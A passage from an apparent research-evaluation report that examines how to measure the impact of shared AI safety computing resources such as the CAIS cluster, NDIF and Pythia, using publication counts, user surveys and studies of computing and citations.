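The exact match is slightly odd, because the earlier count stopped in November. Either no paper appeared in the last weeks of 2023 or CAIS assigned those papers to 2024, in which case the 2024 count covers about thirteen months. On that basis, output rose from three or four papers a month to about six. This rise doesn't show that the cluster became busier or its users more productive, because papers come out months after the computing is done. A project that began in the summer of 2023 could easily have appeared in the 2024 count.

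The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) probably hears about more papers than a search of acknowledgements would find. It requires project leaders to report on their research three times a year, just after the deadlines of three large AI conferences, and they lose access to its cluster if they don't. But the requirement covers only people who still have access, and projects initially get only one or two four-month periods. A group that leaves the cluster and publishes a year later doesn't have to report the paper. Current users have an incentive to count papers generously, because a longer list helps them keep their access.

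The count also gives every paper the same weight. CAIS doesn't limit the number of GPUs or GPU hours that approved projects can use, so one paper may have needed a thousand times as much computing as another.

#### Whose papers they are

By September 2025, the public list on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster page had just over 50 entries, about half the 109 papers CAIS had claimed nine months earlier. Eight of the entries have CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an author, so the list includes CAIS's own research as well as work by outside groups.

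Papers by CAIS's own staff may show that CAIS does useful research, but they are weak evidence of what changed when it opened its cluster to others. The staff would have needed GPUs whether or not CAIS shared any, and CAIS would presumably have rented some for them. Papers by outside researchers are better evidence, and there seem to be plenty of them. Excluding every paper with Hendrycks's name, the public list still has more than 40, from universities in several countries.

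#### The 4,000 citations

Dividing 4,000 citations by 109 papers gives an average of about 37, but this is a poor guide to the typical paper because citations concentrate heavily on a few papers in almost every field. In a hypothetical split where five papers received 3,000 of the citations, the other 104 would average fewer than ten each, and a funder who took 37 as typical would greatly overestimate how often most of the papers were cited.

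CAIS's cluster page links to a Google Scholar profile that shows how many citations each supported paper has. The most cited are probably *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, *DecodingTrust*, *Representation Engineering*, *HarmBench* and *The Reversal Curse*. CAIS presents all of these except *The Reversal Curse* as highlights of its own research in its annual reviews. If these papers account for most of the 4,000 citations, the total mainly measures work that CAIS took part in. An evaluator interested in outside users should recalculate the total without papers by CAIS authors and report the median citations per paper as well as the mean.

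Some of the 4,000 citations also come from other papers that used the cluster. The Center for AI Safety names four of the 77 new papers from 2024, and two of them, *AttnGCG* and *Decoding Compressed Trust*, extend earlier papers on the cluster's list, as their titles show. Each such paper raises the paper count and, through its references, the citation count. The effect on the total is probably small. If each of the 77 cited three earlier papers from the cluster, they would account for 231 citations, about 6% of the total. The cluster also supported successive papers on the same problem, which is roughly what Zakaria and colleagues meant by a platform.

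Citations can miss the most important use of a paper. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US and British AI safety institutes relied on *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for whether a model can be made to behave harmfully, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This brings *HarmBench* closer to making practice safer than nearly anything else on the list, but a government tester who uses it in a confidential report adds nothing to its citation count.

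#### Research that was otherwise "prohibitive"

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes the cluster as crucial to research that would otherwise be "computationally prohibitive". Neither the number of papers nor their citations can show what would have happened without the cluster. CAIS had some evidence from its 2023 user survey, in which 70% of the labs that responded considered their project impossible in its current scope without the cluster and the other 30% reported faster progress. But the review makes the claim about the cluster's research in general, not only about projects like those of the 70%.

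It doesn't fit every paper on the list. Gade and colleagues, for example, retrained Llama 2 for only a few hundred dollars. They must have spent more than that on failed runs and comparisons, but many university groups could afford a project that cost ten times as much. *DecodingTrust* mainly assesses OpenAI's GPT models, which run only on company servers, though the CAIS cluster may well have been useful for other parts of the project.

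For other papers the claim is quite plausible. Researchers who retrain a large model many times, or test dozens of attacks against dozens of models, can easily use more computing than a department owns. To find out how many of the 109 papers belong in this group, someone would need to know how many GPU hours each project used, which CAIS's scheduler already records, and how much computing the researchers could otherwise have obtained.

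#### After 2024

CAIS tightened its access rules after the second set of totals. By September 2025 it had limited access to Schmidt Sciences grantees, and by November it had closed the general application form. Under the newer documentation, Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, a principal investigator must contact an administrator to get access. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the cluster among the organisation's active projects but gives no newer figures.

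The Schmidt rule changes the meaning of any later count. Each new outside group now has a grant that pays for the same research, so CAIS and Schmidt Sciences can each correctly list the resulting paper. Adding their lists together would count it twice. Because Schmidt Sciences selects these groups, it is also hard to compare papers per user before and after the change.

### NDIF's list

NDIF tracks papers by asking researchers to cite the 2025 conference paper *NNsight and NDIF: Democratizing Access to Foundation Model Internals* and to email the team when they publish, which "helps us track our impact". In April 2026, its page listed 32 papers, including some at the main machine learning conferences.

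The requested citation covers both the NNsight library and NDIF's servers, so a student who runs NNsight on a laptop cites the same paper as a group that sends experiments to the servers. NSF pays for the servers and would want to know how many of the 32 papers needed them, which can't be told from the citation alone. NDIF could match authors against its user accounts. It could also ask for one extra sentence in the acknowledgements whenever a paper contains results from the servers.

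The list of 32 papers is more likely to be too short than too long, because it depends on authors following a request, and Du and colleagues found that many don't. Papers that appeared before the conference paper may also cite something else. The 32 shouldn't be compared directly with the 109 from CAIS, because NDIF can only ask, whereas CAIS can cut off project leaders who don't report.

The two totals also cannot be added, because the users overlap. David Bau of Northeastern University, the last author on the paper that NDIF asks people to cite, is also an author of five papers on the CAIS cluster's public list. If any of those papers also used NNsight, it could properly appear on both lists.

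The overlap extends to models and software. According to Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, the cluster keeps shared copies of popular models, Pythia among them. A researcher could study Pythia on the cluster with TransformerLens and write one paper, which the providers of all three resources could then claim. Anyone who totalled the three lists would find three papers. (Because the group loads the shared copy, it may also add nothing to Pythia's downloads on Hugging Face, so the paper could be the only public trace of the work.)

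### Pythia and TransformerLens

Citation counts for Pythia and TransformerLens err in different directions. Pythia has a conventional paper, which EleutherAI and its collaborators presented at a machine learning conference in 2023. Databases index such papers well, so they will find most of the citations, but it is difficult to work out why people cited the paper.

Some authors cite Pythia because they ran experiments on its checkpoints. Others compared it with a new small language model of similar size that they had built, cited it as an example of an open model, or borrowed a detail from its training. Each citation adds one to the count, but only the experiments on checkpoints are clearly the use EleutherAI intended. Comparing a new commercial model with Pythia is also real use, but it may have nothing to do with safety.

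For TransformerLens, the larger problem is that citation counts miss papers that use it. Its developers ask users to cite the code, with Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom as authors, but citation databases handle software less reliably than papers. Some researchers cite it as a website, leave out Bloom, or only give a link in a footnote, and a database may split these citations into several records or record none of them. Some also use TransformerLens through another library built on it and cite only that library.

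Interpretability researchers often publish the code behind their results, which can settle many of these cases. A program that uses the TransformerLens library has to include a line that loads it by name. Searching for that line finds use that the paper never mentions and excludes papers that only refer to the library in passing. The search misses work whose code is private, including much of the work inside AI companies. The line also doesn't prove that the final results relied on the library, since researchers leave old lines in place.

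### Correcting for papers that didn't use the tool

An evaluator can estimate how many citing papers really used a tool without reading all of them. Take a library with 500 citing papers. (The numbers here and below are invented.) The evaluator draws 50 of the 500 at random, reads them and finds that 20 report results obtained with the library. That is 40%, so the estimate for the whole set is

500 × 20/50 = 200 papers.

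A different 50 papers would have given a somewhat different answer. The usual 95% margin for a sample of this size is about 13 percentage points either way, so the range is roughly 135 to 265. Even this wide range is far below the raw figure of 500. If the evaluator read 200 papers and again found 40%, the range would narrow to about 175 to 225.

The sample has to be random, because reading the 50 most-cited papers, or the first 50 that a search engine returns, could give a very different share. The evaluator also needs a written rule for what counts as use, because borderline cases are common, such as a paper that uses TransformerLens for one figure in an appendix. If two people apply the rule separately and disagree about 10 of the 50 papers, the rule needs work before anyone multiplies the sample count by ten.

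While reading each paper, the evaluator can also record whether the work concerns safety, whether the tool was essential to the main result, and which other shared resources the authors used. This takes little extra time and allows more than one estimate. If half of the 20 papers that used the library were about safety, about 100 of the estimated 200 uses would be in safety papers, with a proportionally wider margin of error because that estimate is based on only 10 papers.

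### Correcting for papers that nobody found

Sampling the citing papers can't reveal users who never cited the tool. To estimate how many there are, an evaluator can run two separate searches and see how much their results overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what proportion of a later catch is marked.

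Suppose that a search of reference lists finds 60 papers that used a cluster, and users' emails produce 80, with 40 papers in both. Together the searches have found

60 + 80 − 40 = 100 different papers.

The emails included 40 of the 60 papers from the reference lists, or two-thirds. If the emails also cover two-thirds of all the papers that used the cluster, then 80 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is

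60 × 80 / 40 = 120.

So about 20 papers used the cluster and escaped both searches.

This calculation assumes that the searches are independent: a paper that one of them finds must be no more and no less likely than any other to turn up in the other. That is often untrue of research papers. Conscientious authors tend both to cite a resource and to email its operators, while careless ones do neither. Imagine 200 papers, half by each type of author. Each search finds 80 of the conscientious authors' papers, with 64 in common, and only 10 of the careless authors' papers, with 1 in common. Each search has then found 90 papers in all, and 65 are in both. The formula gives

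90 × 90 / 65 ≈ 125,

when the true number is 200. With conscientious and careless authors mixed together, the method still improves on simply counting the 115 papers found, but not by much.

The estimate can also be too large. Some authors may feel that emailing the operators is enough and leave out the citation, which makes the overlap too small. Poor matching has the same effect, because AI papers often appear online under one title and at a conference under another. If the evaluator failed to recognise 10 of the 40 shared papers as the same work, the overlap would fall to 30 and the estimate would rise from 120 to 160.

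The evaluator should therefore match papers by authors as well as title, and remove any that didn't use the resource before comparing the searches. Choosing searches that depend on different people's habits also helps. Matching authors' names against the cluster's account records doesn't rely on anyone remembering to write an acknowledgement, so it complements a citation search better than emails do. NDIF and CAIS already hold the account records they would need.

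## What users say they would have done without it

Even a complete list of the papers that used a cluster would include some that would have appeared without it. Evaluators therefore ask the authors, who usually know best what their alternatives were. Each answer is the author's own estimate of Y(0), the unobserved outcome without the resource.

### Wording the question

A good survey question offers outcomes that a researcher can tell apart. It could ask whether, without the cluster, they would have dropped the project, finished it later, run a smaller version, done the same work on other machines, or studied something else. If they would have used other machines, the cluster saved somebody money but didn't change the research. Without the "something else" option, the survey will miss research that the cluster displaced.

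An interviewer can go further and ask what a user means by "impossible." A professor may mean that her university owns no GPUs, or that she never looked up what it would cost to rent some.

"Without it" can mean that one group loses access or that the whole cluster closes. A group that lost only its own access might borrow a colleague's machines, but if the cluster closed, the colleague might need them. Users naturally answer as if only they had lost access, so adding up their answers may understate the effect of ending the program.

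Small differences in wording can change the answers a lot. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. One question was how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI. Another was what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. The answers should agree, since someone who needs two months for a month's work produces half as much per month, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy. The median increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three such questions, while the median was 3 times when METR asked about speed.

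METR had expected speed to come out higher, because people with AI tools take on extra tasks that are quick with the tools but matter less. Free GPUs could have the same effect. A group might run experiments much faster than before, including many it would not have thought worth paying for.

### From answers to a count

Suppose an evaluator asks each project leader for the chance, p, that the project would have gone ahead anyway. The additionality-weighted count is the sum, over all projects, of one minus that chance:

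additionality-weighted count = Σ (1 − pᵢ).

Here are five invented projects.

| Project | What its leader says about the alternative | Chance of going ahead anyway | One minus that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No other machine was large enough | 10% | 0.9 |
| B | A company might have lent GPUs | 30% | 0.7 |
| C | Another program might have accepted it | 50% | 0.5 |
| D | A grant would probably have paid for rented GPUs | 80% | 0.2 |
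| E | The department's own cluster, six months later | 100% | 0.0 |

The total is

0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.0 = 2.3.

The cluster's publication list would include five projects, but based on the leaders' own answers, the expected number that depended on the cluster is about 2.3. This figure doesn't identify which projects they were.

Project E adds nothing to the total, although the cluster brought it forward by six months, so the evaluator should report time saved separately. The total also depends on what counts as "going ahead". Suppose the leader of project A would certainly have run the study on smaller models without the cluster. If that counts, A's chance of going ahead becomes 100% and the total falls to 1.4. Whether it should count depends on whether the smaller models would have given the same result.

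The CAIS user survey has this ambiguity. In it, 70% of labs said their project would have been impossible "in its current scope" without the cluster, and 30% reported faster progress. If none of the first group's projects would have happened without the cluster, and all of the second group's would have, the cluster would get credit for 0.7 of a project for each one it supported. If half of the first group would have reached the same finding with fewer GPUs, the figure would be 0.35.

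The formula also leaves out displacement. Suppose group B shelved another study to do this one, and would have done that study if this one had fallen through. The group then completes one project with or without the cluster, so B's net contribution drops from 0.7 to zero and the total from 2.3 to 1.6.

### Jetstream2's 2024 assessment

Jetstream2 is a cloud computing system that Indiana University runs with NSF money. Researchers can start a virtual machine on it when they need one instead of waiting in a queue. *Jetstream2 Community Assessment Summary Report* (Wernert and Miles, 2024) describes a survey of everyone who had accessed the system in the previous twelve months. The university invited 1,932 people, sent up to five reminders, and got at least a partial response from 253. The report gives the response rate as 12%, though 253 of 1,932 is 13%. Only 192 people, about a tenth of those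 invited, rated how important the system was to their research.

Of those 192, 184 (95.8%) called Jetstream2 important or extremely important, but these ratings don't show what they would have done without it. One respondent valued it as a replacement for the commercial clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose prices had been rising. Without Jetstream2, that user would have had to pay more, and perhaps do less research if the money ran out.

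The share of respondents who gave the top rating rose from 28% in 2016, when the survey covered an earlier version of the system, to 67% in 2024. Users may have come to rely on it more. The share could also have risen without anyone changing their opinion, because people tend to leave a system that doesn't suit them. One respondent in 2024 had already stopped using Jetstream2 because its GPUs were too small. The 2016 figure is also based on only 47 responses.

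The questionnaire had no multiple-choice question about alternatives. The closest item was an open-ended prompt, "How has the use of Jetstream2 improved your ability to perform research?", which presupposes an improvement. One team replied that they "simply could not perform our research without it". Another researcher thought that Jetstream2's features had "probably doubled the efficiency" of their work. The first answer suggests a p near zero, and the second a p near one with a large saving in time.

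Some comments are more persuasive because they describe the user's alternatives. One lab had, in practice, no other access to high-performance computing, so it could train its models only on Jetstream2. An independent researcher was trying projects that would otherwise have cost too much. These are believable accounts of work that would not have happened without the infrastructure, but respondents chose whether to comment and what to comment on (one said only that they worked there), so the comments can't be turned into a percentage.

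### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that concerns interpretability directly. It describes a trial of the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), an eight-GPU service compatible with NDIF. A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany built the service because NDIF's American machines are mostly closed to Europeans without a US collaborator. The trial ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. From 29 applicants, the team chose 16 people from seven countries, partly for their expertise and partly because they explicitly needed heavy computing.

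About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time. A further 33% put the saving at 30–50%, and one person put it above 50%. Of these users, 83.3% had partly integrated the service into their research, and all of them wanted to keep their access.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that participation in the feedback was "relatively low" but don't say how many users responded. The percentages would fit six respondents, with the time-savings answers split three, two and one, and five of the six making up the 83.3%. If so, ten of the 16 users didn't answer, and each respondent accounts for almost 17 percentage points.

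Users who report saving time also imply that they would have done the work anyway. A ten-week task that took seven to nine weeks with eDIF adds nothing to the additionality-weighted count, though the saved weeks may have been valuable. It is also unclear what users were comparing eDIF with, such as a slow machine at their own university or a rented one.

Users' choice of models gives some indication of what they could have done elsewhere. They mostly ran GPT-2, whose small version fits on an ordinary laptop, and a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which one good GPU can handle. They only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter model, which took five of eDIF's eight GPUs and which few small groups could run themselves. Most of the use therefore didn't require shared hardware on anything like eDIF's scale. The trial lasted only six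 weeks, though, and users might have run larger models more often in a longer one, since it makes sense to start with small models when learning a new system. Convenience was probably a large part of eDIF's value, and users praised remote execution as an advantage over TransformerLens.

### What researchers say holds them back

A resource is more likely to change research if it supplies what researchers lack. For *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about their needs. More of them named talent than computing as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they pursued. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of computing. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Resource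 Democratization*, using the same survey but reporting more than 500 participants.

The results of CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* are now mainly of historical interest because the data come from June and July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and large language models took over much of the field. Even then, the researchers who used the most computing worried most about not having enough. AI safety researchers who retrain large models are probably more like that group than like the average respondent.

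*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic researchers about the equipment they could use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a typical respondent to that survey could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These results are compatible with CSET's finding, since a lab can be short of GPUs and have even more trouble hiring good people.

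Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academics could do with such equipment. They found that a lab with four GPUs could reproduce the one-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days. EleutherAI originally trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. A professor with four GPUs might well tell a survey that she could not train such a model, and she would be wrong if she needed only one run. But a study that needed twenty runs would take her 360 days, which might put it out of reach.

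In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors about the computing used in 312 papers on large general-purpose models. Accepted papers in their wider dataset used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal's typical respondent had available. This doesn't show that four GPUs are enough, because every eligible paper was finished and public. The survey therefore excluded any projects that researchers had dropped because they needed many more GPUs.

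There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of AI safety researchers, but experts have described the constraints. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), independent researchers often lack the computing, money and infrastructure to study training methods as effectively as companies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) emphasises that outside evaluators rarely if ever see the internals or training data of the leading companies' models. If a project is limited by that lack of access, a grant of GPU hours won't solve the problem, and NDIF helps only where an open model is an adequate substitute. Asking applicants whether they most need GPUs, engineers or access to a particular model would be an easy way to find out how common each problem is.

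### NSF's plan for the NAIRR pilot

NSF had a chance to ask such questions on a much larger scale. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) for fiscal 2026, the year to the end of September, included an evaluation of the NAIRR pilot, if resources allowed. It was to address one of two questions:

- What lessons from the pilot, in one priority topic, can inform the design and expansion of the full program?
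- What early outcomes or breakthroughs has NAIRR-supported research or training produced in one of those topics?

The candidate topics were "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", human health, and environment and infrastructure. Two of the six possible evaluations would concern safety. The proposed methods were interviews, document review and descriptive analysis, using data on supported projects, recordings of annual meetings, and material from a working group on users' experience.

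Neither question is about what would have happened without NAIRR. An evaluator could answer the second by listing impressive results, even if the same teams might have obtained some of them on other machines. The interviewers could still ask about alternatives. The other sources are less promising, because speakers at an annual meeting present what they achieved and have little reason to mention that they could have done the work on rented GPUs.

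The same plan includes a more useful idea for a different program, Research Experiences for Undergraduates, which pays for students to take part in research. NSF was considering a short survey of people it had turned down for the program, to measure unmet demand in particular fields. A similar survey of unsuccessful NAIRR applicants could ask whether they went ahead with their projects, how, and how much later. They would be reporting what they did without NAIRR, whereas successful applicants can only imagine what they would have done.

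NSF does not appear to have published an evaluation of the pilot by autumn 2026, though it may have finished one or still be working on it. NSF's *Evaluation and Assessment* page features a May 2026 report on technical workforce training instead. The nearest publication on NAIRR is Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting Final Report* (2026), which records talks and discussions at the meeting Internet2 ran. The evaluation was meant to inform the design of the permanent program, but Allen and Taufer note that the new operations centre is already working out how that program will run.

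### How far to trust the answers

People who benefit from a resource usually want to keep it. Jetstream2's consent form told respondents that the results might be used in funding proposals, and one of them wrote in to encourage NSF to continue the service. Even an honest researcher who thinks their project had a 20% to 50% chance of going ahead without the resource may report 20%. Pride can bias answers in the other direction, since some researchers like to think they would have found the GPUs somehow, but on balance incentives probably raise the additionality-weighted count.

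Low response is harder to correct. Some 1,740 of the people invited to the Jetstream2 survey gave no rating of its importance to their research. Among those who did, 95.8% called it important, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9.5%, if all the others thought it unimportant, to 99.6%, if they all thought it important. The true share is surely well inside that range, but it can't be estimated from the answers alone. Since the invitations were personal, the university could compare the usage records of respondents and nonrespondents and give more weight to any underrepresented group. That would help with differences in usage but not with differences in opinion between equally heavy users.

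#### METR's developer trial

People can also be mistaken without any incentive to exaggerate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. Chance then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI tools. The effect was

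S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. METR used a statistical model to estimate it, allowing for how hard the programmers expected each task to be.

The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. The 95% range for the measured effect was an increase of 2% to 39%, so they were wrong about the direction even at the low end.

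The programmers in METR's study were well placed to judge the tool, because each had recently worked both with and without it and was paid by the hour whatever the result. Users of a GPU cluster have usually never done the same project without it. Asking outside experts may not solve the problem either, since the economists and machine learning specialists METR consulted wrongly predicted time savings of 39% and 38%.

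The trial is stronger evidence against claims about speed, such as the time savings in the eDIF pilot or the faster progress that 30% of labs reported to CAIS, than against claims that a project had no alternative. People struggle to estimate minutes saved across dozens of tasks, but most know whether their department owns a machine that can hold a 70-billion-parameter model. They are more likely to be wrong about whether they would have rented one or asked a collaborator.

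METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the newcomers an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

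METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be taken as the current effect. Developers' beliefs about their speed did differ from the measurements in 2025, but nobody has shown that the gap is still as large or that it would be the same for GPUs. The second trial also shows that selection can bias an experiment as well as a survey when people are unwilling to give up a tool they like.

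### Why ask anyway

Surveys take little time or money. Jetstream2's took each respondent under ten minutes, and a program that already requires progress reports could add three questions to them at almost no cost. Surveys can also reach every user, including those whose projects failed and produced no paper.

Users can also explain why they value a system. In their comments, Jetstream2 users mention the freedom to install their own software and to work with collaborators whom their university's network would keep out. A usage log wouldn't record either reason, so a funder who relied on the log might replace the system with a faster one that offered neither freedom. Users can also correct the record of how much computing they needed. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues had both the number of GPUs stated in the paper and the number an author reported using, and the author's number was higher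 for 46.4% of them. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs may have been used for experiments left out of the paper. An evaluator who judged from the paper alone whether a project could have run elsewhere would often underestimate what it needed.

Better questions should reduce the errors. METR recommends asking managers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work. For a cluster, the equivalent might be whoever runs the university's own machines. It also helps to ask about checkable facts, such as how many other GPUs the group could use, whether it had asked for a price and whether it had applied elsewhere. METR looked closely at seven of its 349 survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

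A program that turns applicants away can test the stated chances themselves. Suppose that 40 refused applicants had said, on average, that they had a 25% chance of going ahead without the cluster, and that two years later 18 of them, or 45%, had done so. (These numbers are invented.) Their estimates were 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to each of the five stated chances in the earlier table, up to a maximum of 100%, gives

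0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.0 + 0.0 = 1.5

additional projects instead of 2.3. The correction assumes that successful applicants misjudge their prospects by as much as unsuccessful ones do. It also works only if applicants give their estimates in confidence, because anyone who expects the selection panel to see the answer has a reason to sound desperate.

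## Comparisons across the published literature

An evaluator can compare thousands of published papers without contacting their authors. Evaluators usually compare papers written with more of some resource to papers written with less of it, or recent papers to older ones. The second group in each comparison stands in for Y(0), the outcome without the resource.

### Which models interpretability researchers study

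The count closest to AI safety infrastructure comes from the team that built NDIF. For an early version of *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that NDIF asks its users to cite, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers from a recent review of interpretability research and recorded the largest open model each one studied. They then looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. Where a model had no recorded score, they filled one in from similar models.

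Among the surveyed papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40%. Much better open models were available for at least part of that period, and a small number of papers used models scoring 70% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable models can't fully explain the use of weaker ones, and that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason.

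The papers came out too early for NDIF to have influenced many of them, so the 60.6% is a baseline. It measures the problem NDIF was meant to solve and doesn't show whether NDIF solved it. The figure comes from people with a service to promote, but they explain their method clearly enough for someone else to repeat it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field at length but doesn't count which models researchers use. The "interpretability gap" it describes is between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Its bibliography would be a reasonable source of papers for a new count, although some of any change could come from the two reviews favouring different kinds of work.

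A new count would also need a different threshold, because small models have improved. Llama-3.1 8B, which runs on one good GPU, scores far above 40% on MMLU. A student who switched to it from GPT-2 would move out of the 60.6% even if NDIF had played no part in the switch. It would be better to measure how far each paper's model fell short of the best open model at the time, or to count the papers whose models were too large for an ordinary lab to run.

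Even then, a wide gap wouldn't necessarily mean that researchers lacked access. Some choose small models because they suit the question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies which internal components models use for a task and whether those components change with the input. It uses five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model processes) are public, so it was possible to count how often each unit appeared in training. That count would not have been possible with a far more capable model whose training data was secret.

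Pythia models of that size score close to chance on MMLU. In the NDIF team's survey, a paper like this would count as evidence that researchers are stuck with weak models, but it actually shows one piece of shared infrastructure being used as intended. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) goes further and calls for more open models with controlled training, because companies and researchers mostly release models for their own purposes, so the available ones aren't a representative sample of possible models. The share of papers on small models could therefore rise because of one resource and fall because of another, and a funder could see either change as a success.

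Habit also affects which models researchers use. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, covers four models, chosen partly for their prominence in the field and ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 8B. Anyone who wants a place on its leaderboard has a reason to use the same four. Users in the European eDIF trial also kept mostly to small models, although they had access to a much larger one.

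A repeat count could deal with some of this by recording any reason given in each paper for the choice of model. It could start with the papers on NDIF's list. If most of those used models that would fit on a laptop, it would be hard to credit NDIF with any narrowing of the gap across the field.

### Computing power and citations

Two large studies examine whether papers that used more computing have more influence. Both cover the kinds of conference where much AI safety research appears, though neither is about safety research itself.

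As part of a larger project that included an author survey, Hao and colleagues collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They added papers rejected by or withdrawn from one of the conferences, for a total of 6,517. They measured computing by the number of GPUs and by teraflops, the trillions of calculations per second that the hardware can perform. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with teraflops. They describe these correlations in words and charts without giving coefficients, so it is hard to say how much stronger the second one is.

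Accepted papers had used more computing on average than rejected ones and had larger teams, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar. Hao and colleagues interpret these results slightly differently in their discussion and conclusion. In the discussion, they emphasise that more GPUs do not inherently lead to more impact, while in the conclusion they write that greater computing power translates into a higher likelihood of publishing in top venues. The data support an association between computing and both outcomes, but don't settle whether computing causes either.

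The data also have large gaps, with only 16.5% of the papers stating how many GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues could check their extraction on the 312 papers in the author survey. Authors supplied a GPU count for 288 of them, human readers found one in the text of 172, and the language model that processed the full dataset found one in 116. Citations are also extremely uneven, with a mean of 40 and a median of 8, so one heavily cited paper can change an institution's average.

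Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, published a more careful analysis in August. They examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, from 2020 to 2025. For each paper, they took the largest set of GPUs mentioned and calculated

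capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU.

This measures equipment, so two papers that used eight identical GPUs get the same figure whether the GPUs ran for an hour or a month. Only 5,360 papers gave enough detail to calculate it. For citations, Chen and colleagues used the 2,194 of these that had complete data and appeared by 2023, which left time for other researchers to cite them. They compared papers from the same conference and year, and adjusted for topic, team size and the number of organisations involved.

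| Outcome | Change with ten times the capability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic that year | +3.5 percentile points | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| Citation rank in the wider field, from the OpenAlex database | +1.3 percentile points | −0.5 to 3.0 |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | 36% to 90% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited 10% | +3.8 percentage points | 1.1 to 6.5 |
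| Chance of a conference award | +0.9 percentage points | 0.0 to 1.7 |

Going from one GPU to eight of the same type is a little less than a tenfold increase, and the first row implies a gain of about 3.2 percentile points. A paper at the 50th percentile of its topic would move to about the 53rd. This is compatible with a 61% increase in expected citations, because moving a paper from the 90th percentile to the 99th adds only nine points to its rank but may multiply its citations many times over. The estimate of expected citations therefore depends much more on a few very successful papers than the percentile estimate does.

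Chen and colleagues stress that computing explains little of the variation in influence. Adding it to their main model raised R², the share of variation the model accounts for, by 0.0042, or less than half a percentage point. This is a good reason not to judge a paper by its hardware, but a weaker one for funders to lose interest in GPUs. Citations vary for so many reasons that even a worthwhile improvement would leave R² almost unchanged.

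Their simpler comparisons support the same conclusion. Each year, the 20% of papers with the most capability had 84% to 90% of all the reported capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Both studies found that papers using more computing tend to get more citations, though plenty of influential papers used little. Their results differ on which aspect of computing matters. In Hao and colleagues' data, total speed is more closely related to citations than the number of GPUs is. Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was more consistently related to citations, and was the only measure with solid evidence of a link to awards. One possible reason for the difference is that Hao and colleagues combined NLP conferences with general machine learning conferences, whose papers get more citations.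 If papers at the general conferences also use faster hardware, speed will appear to matter even if it makes no difference within either group.

The two studies also differ on industry affiliation. Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between computing and whether the senior author worked in industry or at a university. In Chen and colleagues' data, papers with any industry author reported 85% more capability, after adjustment for year, topic and conference. Many of those papers have a professor as senior author and a company co-author who may well have provided the GPUs, so counting any industry author probably captures more of the computing that companies supply.

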